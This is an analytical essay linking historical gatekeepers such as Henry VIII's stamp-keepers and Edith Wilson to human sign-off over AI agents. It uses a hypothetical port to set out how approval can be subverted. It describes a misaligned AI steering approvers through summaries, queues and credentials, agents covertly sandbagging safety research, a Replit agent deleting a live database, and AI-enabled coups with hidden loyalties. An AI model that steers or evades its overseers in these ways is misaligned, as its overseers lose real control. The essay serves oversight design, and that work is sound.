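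Head (2025), in *Was There a Seymour–Paget Coup After All?*, uses papers from the fall of Norfolk's family to establish the dates. He concludes that Henry and Paget had agreed the gifts and the will by 30 December, that the stamping took place in front of the king, and that nobody needed to forge anything later. The Tudor Society's *30 December 1546* reports that historian Suzannah Lipscomb also thinks Henry was in control to the end.

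If Head is right, he has answered the charge about the stamp, but he hasn't ruled out that the men around Henry influenced what the king wanted. Henry left out Stephen Gardiner, a conservative bishop, and had just turned on Norfolk, and both changes suited the religious reformers in the privy chamber. People who talked to the sick king every day could have persuaded him that these men were dangerous, and he would then have signed the same will with his own pen. The mark test separates the two charges, because giving Henry sole use of the stamp would have prevented forgery but not persuasion.

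### Edith Wilson and the president's bedroom

On 2 October 1919, a stroke paralysed US President Woodrow Wilson's left side. The Constitution let the vice-president take over if the president was unable to do the job, but it didn't specify who should decide that. Klein writes on the History website that no government official saw Wilson for nearly a month.

In *How Edith Wilson Kept Herself—and Her Husband—in the White House*, a book excerpt in Smithsonian magazine, Rebecca Boggs Roberts describes how Edith Wilson, the president's wife, handled callers. She told them that he was as sharp as ever but suffering from nervous exhaustion, and offered to take him a message and bring back his reply. Most people accepted this and wrote, usually to her. His doctor, Cary Grayson, and his secretary, Joseph Tumulty, helped her.

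According to President Profiles' *The end of the Wilson administration*, Edith Wilson carried important papers into the president's room, read them to him and wrote his instructions in the margins. She and his doctor, Cary Grayson, decided who could see him. She also chose what he heard, and officials came to recognise his decisions by her handwriting. They couldn't tell from a note in the margin whether he had dictated it, agreed to it or not known about it.

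Edith Wilson denied having governed. National First Ladies Library's *Edith Wilson* quotes her as saying that she never made a decision on public affairs, and that her only decision was when to present matters to her husband. That quotation omits some words. A fuller version on a history blog, Potus Geeks' *Mrs. Wilson Takes Charge*, adds that she decided "what was important and what was not". This is a much larger admission, because a paper she presented late could still get an answer from the president, whereas one she considered unimportant would never get one.

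By December many people in Washington doubted that Wilson was in charge. The secretary of state, Robert Lansing, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he hadn't consulted Wilson since September. Albert Fall, a Republican senator who had shouted in the chamber that "Mrs. Wilson is president", wanted to see for himself. Mexico was holding an American consular agent, William Jenkins, which gave Fall an excuse to visit. The committee sent him and a Democrat, Gilbert Hitchcock, to ask for Wilson's views on the case.

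Fall expected a refusal, but the White House invited the two men to come at 2:30 that afternoon, 5 December. In the bedroom beforehand, Edith Wilson drew a blanket over her husband's left side. Tumulty put the Senate's report on Mexico within reach of Wilson's good right hand, and Grayson arranged the chairs so that the visitors would see little of his left side.

Wilson greeted Fall with a firm handshake. When Fall said that they had all been praying for him, Wilson asked, "Which way, senator?" When Fall asked whether he had seen the report, Wilson waved it. Edith Wilson took notes, which also meant she did not have to shake Fall's hand. Grayson, who had left to take a telephone call, came back with news that Jenkins was free, so the visit no longer had an official purpose. Fall told the reporters waiting downstairs that the president seemed in excellent shape, mentally and physically.

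The witnesses disagree about the lighting. Roberts describes the bed as being in shadow, and a White House usher recalled that nobody coming from a well-lit part of the house could see properly. Grayson (1919), in *Fall and Hitchcock Interview with the President on the Peace Treaty*, records that Wilson had every electric light turned on, and that the senators stayed more than 45 minutes with no time limit. Grayson was answering accusations that he led a conspiracy, so he had a motive to make the visit sound open. The usher had less at stake. The lighting may not matter much, though, because a blanket would have hidden Wilson's arm either way.

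Grayson's notes also help explain why the visit succeeded. Another senator, George Moses, had written that a brain lesion had paralysed the president's right side. Moses was right about the lesion but wrong about the side. Fox (1919), in *President Wilson, Mind Alert, Jokes With Hitchcock and Fall*, reported that the handshake had dispelled the rumour of a paralysed right hand. By disproving this detail, Wilson discredited people who had been broadly correct. Edith Wilson noted with some satisfaction in her memoir that Fall even told reporters the president could use both sides of his body.

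The open-door test therefore needs more than one meeting. The two visitors came on a single afternoon and sat where their hosts had placed them. If Lansing had been free to drop in any morning, he would probably have found Wilson on a bad day within a week or two.

Historians disagree about Edith Wilson's role. Klein calls her an acting president and quotes the historian John Milton Cooper, who says that whoever controls access to the president "to some extent is president". Deseret News' *This week in history* goes further and describes a coup d'état, although it also reports that a consulting physician, Francis Dercum, had suggested that she act as gatekeeper. President Profiles calls it a myth that she ran the office, arguing that she neither knew how to nor wanted to. Yet it credits her with two momentous decisions of her own, one of them her veto, in mid-October 1919, of a plan by Grayson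 and Dercum.

There is good evidence that Edith Wilson passed on some unwelcome advice. The Senate was refusing to ratify the Treaty of Versailles, which included Wilson's League of Nations, unless he accepted changes. Friends told her that he was killing his own project. Roberts writes that he treated any plea from her to compromise as a betrayal of his principles. So Wilson himself seems to have been the obstinate one on the largest question of that autumn.

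The evidence is much weaker on smaller questions. The notes in the margins support the view that Edith Wilson only relayed her husband's instructions, but they exist only for papers she took into the room. A letter she put aside would have no note, and its sender might have blamed the president, the post or his own poor argument. Historians can count the replies in her handwriting more easily than they can work out how Wilson would have answered the letters she held back.

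Part of the disagreement is over what counts as governing. Edith Wilson may have done little of it if governing means choosing the answers, but she did a great deal if it includes choosing which questions get an answer. An entirely loyal helper would have had the same power, because the president tired quickly and somebody had to choose. Handing over to the vice-president would have ended that power, and she opposed doing so.

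### How one route becomes another

Denny was close to the king before he gained control of the king's signature. This was a natural step, because a ruler who is too tired to sign wants the stamp kept nearby by someone he trusts, and the people already at his bedside meet both conditions. Household officials could also hand out favours, which *Patronage from the Privy Chamber* (2014) treats as one of the most effective means of promoting religious reform at Henry's court.

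Edith Wilson controlled who could see the president, and this gave her control of his paperwork too, because the visitors she turned away wrote to her instead. Officials then came to accept her handwritten notes out of habit. An official who had acted on one note without trouble had a reason to act on the next, and a cabinet that had accepted many could hardly question a new one without casting doubt on everything it had already done.

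Custody can also bring information. Clerc and Denny learned from Clerc's hundred papers who wanted which office, who was backing whom, and how much money was moving. A port registrar who reads each lease before he stamps it learns every tenant's rent, which would be useful to the analyst and more useful to a bidder.

Edward Seymour, Earl of Hertford, was the fastest to turn one form of control into another. When Henry died, his will lay in a locked box to which only Hertford had the key. He kept the key until he had reached the boy king, so Parliament did not hear the will while he was travelling. He arrived in London with Edward in his care, and the other executors made him Lord Protector on 31 January. By 12 March he had the right to choose the council himself. In about six weeks, custody of the will had given him control of timing, then of access to the new king, then formal authority.

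Control of one route doesn't automatically lead to control of another. The Earl of Arlington regulated other people's access to Charles II but couldn't enter the king's bedchamber himself. A gatekeeper gains a second route when the principal, or the people who must obey, find it convenient to let the same person do both jobs, and Charles did not.

### When rival holders check each other

Splitting the three routes among several people protects the principal because each route can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a registrar stamps a false lease. If twenty visitors see the director over the following month, and each has a 5% chance of mentioning it, the chance that she hears of it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the registrar also controls who sees her and admits only two visitors, the chance falls to about 10%, and lower still if he admits only his friends.

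But dividing the roles among several people doesn't help if they all want the same thing. Denny and Gates shared the stamp and were brothers-in-law. Edith Wilson, Grayson and Tumulty could each have exposed the other two, but all three wanted Wilson to stay in office. Tumulty later recalled that he and Grayson both refused to certify the president's incapacity when Lansing raised it. Lansing wanted something different, but he had neither access to Wilson nor any document that could replace a president's decision. He called cabinet meetings on his own initiative, and in February 1920 Wilson demanded his resignation.

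Henry VIII's will forbade any executor to act alone, so that they would check one another. Decisions needed a majority of the 16, which meant nine could act and eight could block. No executor could seize power alone, but a majority could still give it to one of them. Several executors expected gifts from the unwritten will, so they stood to gain more from a Protector who believed in those gifts than from keeping an equal vote.

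The countersigned entries on Clerc's list are a better model. An official outside the privy chamber had to sign the paper before it was stamped, and he risked his position if it was false. His check was incomplete because he saw the text only before it was stamped. To find out whether the king had agreed, he would have needed Denny to let him in to ask.

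## Who gains power when humans approve AI work

An official who countersigned a grant for Henry VIII could check the text but had to take the king's agreement on trust. People who rely on a human sign-off over AI work have a similar problem. The record shows that a named person approved an action, and they infer that a human was in charge of it. That inference needs three premises:

- The approver sees what matters.
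- Only the approver can make the decision binding.
- People with reason to object can reach the approver.

If all three hold, an AI agent can propose anything, but only what an informed person has accepted will bind its organisation.

Filtering defeats the first premise. The port director may read every word on her screen and still not know about a dredging condition that the summary left out. Even if the summary includes the condition, she may miss it because approval fatigue has stopped her from reading closely. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) write in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that human approval is substantive only when the approver can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming a formality, and the approver may have to answer for a result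 she couldn't control.

An agent that can use the approver's signing key doesn't need her approval, and it may be able to make commitments for an organization even without the key. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger to claim a discounted fare after the trip, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, so the airline had to answer for a promise that no approver had seen.

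Control of access defeats the third premise. An approver who had seen everything that mattered would not need to hear from objectors, but she can't tell from the record whether she has. Li and colleagues explain that if two situations leave the same record, nobody who reads only that record can tell them apart. For example, an invented reference in a bibliography looks like a real one until somebody searches for the book. In one of their examples, the Australian government published a Deloitte report containing a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and the error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media.

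When a premise fails, a human may be in charge rather than the AI system. If the port's computer administrator signs a lease with the director's key, the administrator has decided the matter in place of the person the port's statutes chose.

Sign-off may still be worth having when the premises are only mostly true. Suppose an agent proposes one harmful payment a month, and each of the three premises independently holds 90% of the time. All three hold about 73% of the time (0.9³), so sign-off would stop roughly nine of the year's twelve harmful payments. That is worthwhile unless the port's managers believe sign-off stops all twelve and so let the agent handle larger sums.

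### Five approvers at the port

Suppose the port now has five approvers: the director, the finance officer, the lawyer, the harbour master and the chief engineer. A lease needs three approvals within a week. One AI model writes the summary that all five read. An administrator issues and cancels their signing keys, and a queue manager decides which actions need approval, in what order they appear and what happens when an approver doesn't respond.

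Each approver answers 60% of requests in time. Those who answer always approve a sound lease, and if a lease has a serious flaw that the summary mentions, they notice it and refuse 80% of the time. If the approvers act independently, the results depend heavily on the queue manager's choices.

| If an approver doesn't answer | Flawed lease goes ahead | Sound lease goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as refusal | 1.4% | 68% |
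| Silence counts as approval | 54% | 100% |

The queue manager has a legitimate reason to switch to the second rule, because the port loses nearly a third of its sound leases under the first. The switch also lets the flawed lease through, even if nobody wants it approved.

Suppose silence counts as refusal, but the model's summary leaves out the flaw. The flawed lease then looks like a sound one to the approvers, so it goes ahead 68% of the time instead of 1.4%, even though they are as careful as before.

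| Who | Could they get a bad lease through? | Could they block a good one? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | Not alone | Not alone, if enough of the others answer | The other approvers |
| Three approvers together | Yes | Yes | The other two |
| Anyone who can change the model's instructions | Yes, by leaving out the flaw | Yes, by exaggerating a risk | An approver who reads the bids |
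| Credential administrator | Yes, with three keys | Yes, by suspending three keys | An approver who checks the list of signed leases, or finds her key doesn't work |
| Queue manager | Yes, by exempting the lease or changing the default | Yes, by putting it where nobody looks until it lapses | The bidder, if the lease lapses |

Each approver needs two allies to force a lease through, while each person in the last three rows can act alone. Those people still need to know something about the business. An administrator who has never heard of the quay has no reason to lease it to anyone, and a queue manager can let a bad lease through only if somebody has proposed one.

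A port can discover a bad lease more easily than the loss of a good one. It will learn about the dredging when the bill arrives, but it gets no bill when a tenant gives up waiting and goes to another harbour. Anyone investigating the dredging bill will find three valid approvals and start by asking the three approvers why they gave them.

### Who stands to gain

Approvers gain reach, because when agents prepare everything, five people can settle matters that once occupied fifty. They gain less control over each matter. Zheng and colleagues treat proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning and escalating as separate powers. Someone who has only the power to approve can choose among other people's proposals but can't start, reshape or halt anything.

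In an ordinary organisation, the staff who configure the system are probably the most likely to gain power. They can act alone, they have innocent reasons for nearly every change, and few colleagues understand their work well enough to question it. On Mechanic's account, that makes them hard to replace and therefore powerful. They are easy to identify afterwards if the software logs changes to its settings and someone else keeps the log.

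The AI supplier has wider influence but usually less at stake in any one decision. A change to the way its model writes summaries could affect thousands of organisations overnight, but the supplier doesn't care which firm gets the quay, and its customers would leave if they caught it meddling. It has much more at stake when the port decides whether to renew the supplier's own contract, so the port should get any summary of staff complaints about the software from somebody other than the supplier.

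A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users didn't intend. Unlike the others, it could occupy several positions at once, writing the summary, labelling its own request as urgent and using a credential that somebody left accessible. Different copies could work towards the same aim without recruiting one another. In the trial where analysts took their agent's side in 86% of decisions, a coin toss determined the agents' preferences. An agent with preferences of its own might be as persuasive.

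Pistillo and colleagues add another reason an organisation might not know it had such a system. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model, called Hacker-Opus, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from production models. There is less evidence that a misaligned AI would use an approval process in this way. Most of the incidents Pistillo and colleagues cite involve agents that broke into other computers or got round restrictions, which takes different skills from steering an approver. One OpenAI report on their list is closer to that. It describes agents that covertly underperformed on safety research, which misled the people relying on that research about what the agents could do.

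The order of likelihood may differ at a company that builds AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of November 2026. Agents there may therefore write parts of the software that queues, summarises and authorises their own requests, which would put them in the same position as the port's queue manager.

### Decisions that AI companies reserve for people

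Pistillo and colleagues divide decisions in AI research into direction-setting (what to investigate and which experiments to run) and authorisation (consequential choices about whether to go ahead). Agents have made more progress with direction-setting. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left to a person was setting the overall direction. Senior decision-makers, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still handle authorisation.

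OpenAI's written arrangement resembles the port's, with an adviser, a principal and an overseer. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The advisory group has influence because it knows the evidence, but it can't stop a release by itself. Zheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in teams of AI agents, where a "critic" may find a problem but lack the authority to halt the work.

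Anthropic reserves some decisions for people outside its management. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy, the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if Anthropic decides to proceed partly on the basis of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists in the industry. Whether the Trust is brought in therefore depends on how managers describe their own reasoning. If they conclude that a model is safe enough in absolute terms, this approval isn't needed.

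The Trust has some protection against a slanted report. In April 2026, Anthropic changed the policy so that the Trust receives regular briefings, can ask outside reviewers to examine the company's risk reports, and approves the choice of reviewers. The Trust can therefore reject a reviewer who is too close to Anthropic.

Whoever can rewrite such a policy also controls which decisions it reserves. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The company may simply be correcting mistakes quickly, and at least one of the five versions gave the Trust more power. But because the framework is voluntary, an outsider can't tell which approvals a decision needed without knowing which version applied at the time.

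Control of Anthropic is divided too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering documents, the blogger thezvi explains that the Trust elects a majority of the board, while the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. An approver's independence is worth less if the person she refuses can have her replaced, so these voting rules matter even for decisions that shareholders never vote on.

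The share offering also raised the question of what people will still decide as agents do more. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October 2026 filing to risks, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The company warned that AI systems able to take consequential actions "with less human oversight" might cause harm at scale. In an amended version of 2 November, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, it said it may require human approval for certain decisions, which it did not name.

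Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list of decisions reserved for people might include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model inside the company, shutting down agents and weakening the oversight of agents. Until a company publishes such a list, nobody outside can say that an agent has made a decision reserved for people, because there is no agreement on which decisions those are. A company should keep adding to its list, since any list written now may miss decisions nobody has thought of, but that is a poor reason not to have one.

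Even a good list covers only the last step. If agents choose which tests to run, a chief scientist will rely on those tests when deciding whether to release a model.

### When leaders need fewer people

Even if all three premises are true, sign-off could concentrate power when the approver is one person with no human staff. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains the fullest version of this argument. Even dictators rely on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell somebody, which spreads power through society. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need anyone's consent.

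Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through twelve people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that at least one refuses or exposes it is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If AI agents do the work of ten of them and never object, the chance falls to 19%.

Forethought gives the example of a leading AI company that replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The system later carries out harmful but legal instructions, such as building a hidden loyalty to the managers into the next generation of systems. The managers need not have planned a coup when they turned down the limits.

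Forethought acknowledges that the argument depends on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning and cyberattack. It also concedes that AI systems won't be loyal to their leaders by default and that many people will press for systems that obey the law. If that pressure succeeds, replacing staff with AI could make abuse harder, because every copy of a well-built agent would refuse an unlawful order that frightened staff might obey. But a single change to the agent's instructions would end all those refusals at once, so the protection depends on how well those instructions are controlled.

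Another objection, which Schmitt would have recognised, is that a leader with AI staff still depends on the administrator who holds the credentials, the engineers who configure the agents and the company that supplies them, so he has exchanged a large antechamber for a small one. This is true, but these people are a limited check on him. He can bribe, frighten or replace five people more easily than five thousand, and he will depend on even fewer if agents take over the configuring as well.

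Outsiders can also refuse to honour an order, as the courts at Westminster refused to honour the king's seal in 1643. This check works only while the banks, courts and armed forces that receive the order have people, or independently controlled systems, to judge it.

Human staff may also be a weaker check than Forethought assumes. Cigna's doctors had a professional duty to exercise their judgement and still signed refusals in batches. If each of the twelve people had only a 2% chance of objecting, the original chance of exposure would have been 22%, and there would be much less protection to lose. This reduces the danger in routine matters, but it applies less to soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd, whose refusal is the kind Forethought has most in mind.

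Forethought recommends building AI systems with rules against assisting coups, checking the systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and preventing any one person from directing enough military systems to seize power. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that governments can set up some of them so that no one person can remove them.

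### Matching the check to the route

To counter filtering, the port could give one of two approvers a summary from a different developer's model and the other random samples of the original messages. Neither helps if the record is incomplete, so somebody also has to get outside information, for example by calling a bidder's bank.

Split custody works against misuse of marks if it covers both the settings and the leases. The port could require two people, including at least one approver, to agree before anyone changes the signers, the entry rule or the default.

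Direct channels let people get past gatekeepers who block access. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the official in charge of it. Such a channel lets an employee bypass a manager, but the official may do nothing with the report, so an objection at the port would still have to be able to suspend a lease.

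Planted errors test whether the other checks work. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies mix flawed agent proposals with real ones and publish how many of these the human approvers override. American airport security already projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results the assessors already know, or face penalties. Pistillo's employer, Apollo Research, has planted failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would probably gain work from such a rule. But no company has published a comparable test of the people who act on the monitors' reports.

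Suppose the port plants 20 flawed leases in a year and the approvers stop nine. That is 45%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. The port learns more by checking at which step each flaw was missed. If the summaries mentioned only 12 of the flaws, the approvers missed three they could have known about and eight they couldn't, so better summaries would help more than better approvers.

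The port also has to plant sound leases, or an approver could score perfectly by refusing everything. Approvers who suspect a test will read more carefully than usual, so the results probably overstate how well they normally check leases. The person who plants the errors gains power too, because they could slip in a genuine bad lease and, if caught, claim it was a test. An outside auditor can prevent this by getting a list of the planted leases before they enter the queue.

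The queue manager must also decide how often an agent stops for a check. Li and colleagues offer a formula for the longest stretch of work allowed between checks. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the port wants each stretch to be free of errors with probability at least τ, the limit is ln τ ÷ ln p steps, rounded down. With p at 95% and τ at 50%, the limit is 13 steps, so a task of 100 steps needs eight checks. With p at 99%, the limit is 68 steps and the same task needs two.

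How often a human checks the work therefore depends heavily on an estimate of the agent's reliability, which will most likely come from the supplier. The port should measure p on its own tasks. It should also put a check before any action it can't reverse, whatever the formula gives, as Li and colleagues recommend. They cite a Replit programming agent that deleted a live database without permission while changes were forbidden.

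### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Li and colleagues summarise it, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems during use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under the article, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much.

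These provisions mainly support the first premise and the approver's power to refuse. They don't specifically require independent summaries, raw samples or planted errors, though a developer could use all three to show that oversight works. The awareness requirement may not achieve much alone, because many analysts in the coin-toss trial thought the final recommendation was mostly their own.

Article 14 comes closest to split custody in its rule on systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. The article does not give affected people a way to reach the overseer.

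The EU has postponed these duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. If the port used an AI system to rank job applicants, Article 14 would cover it. The article would not cover the lease of the quay or an AI company's decision to train its next model, because neither kind of decision is on the list.
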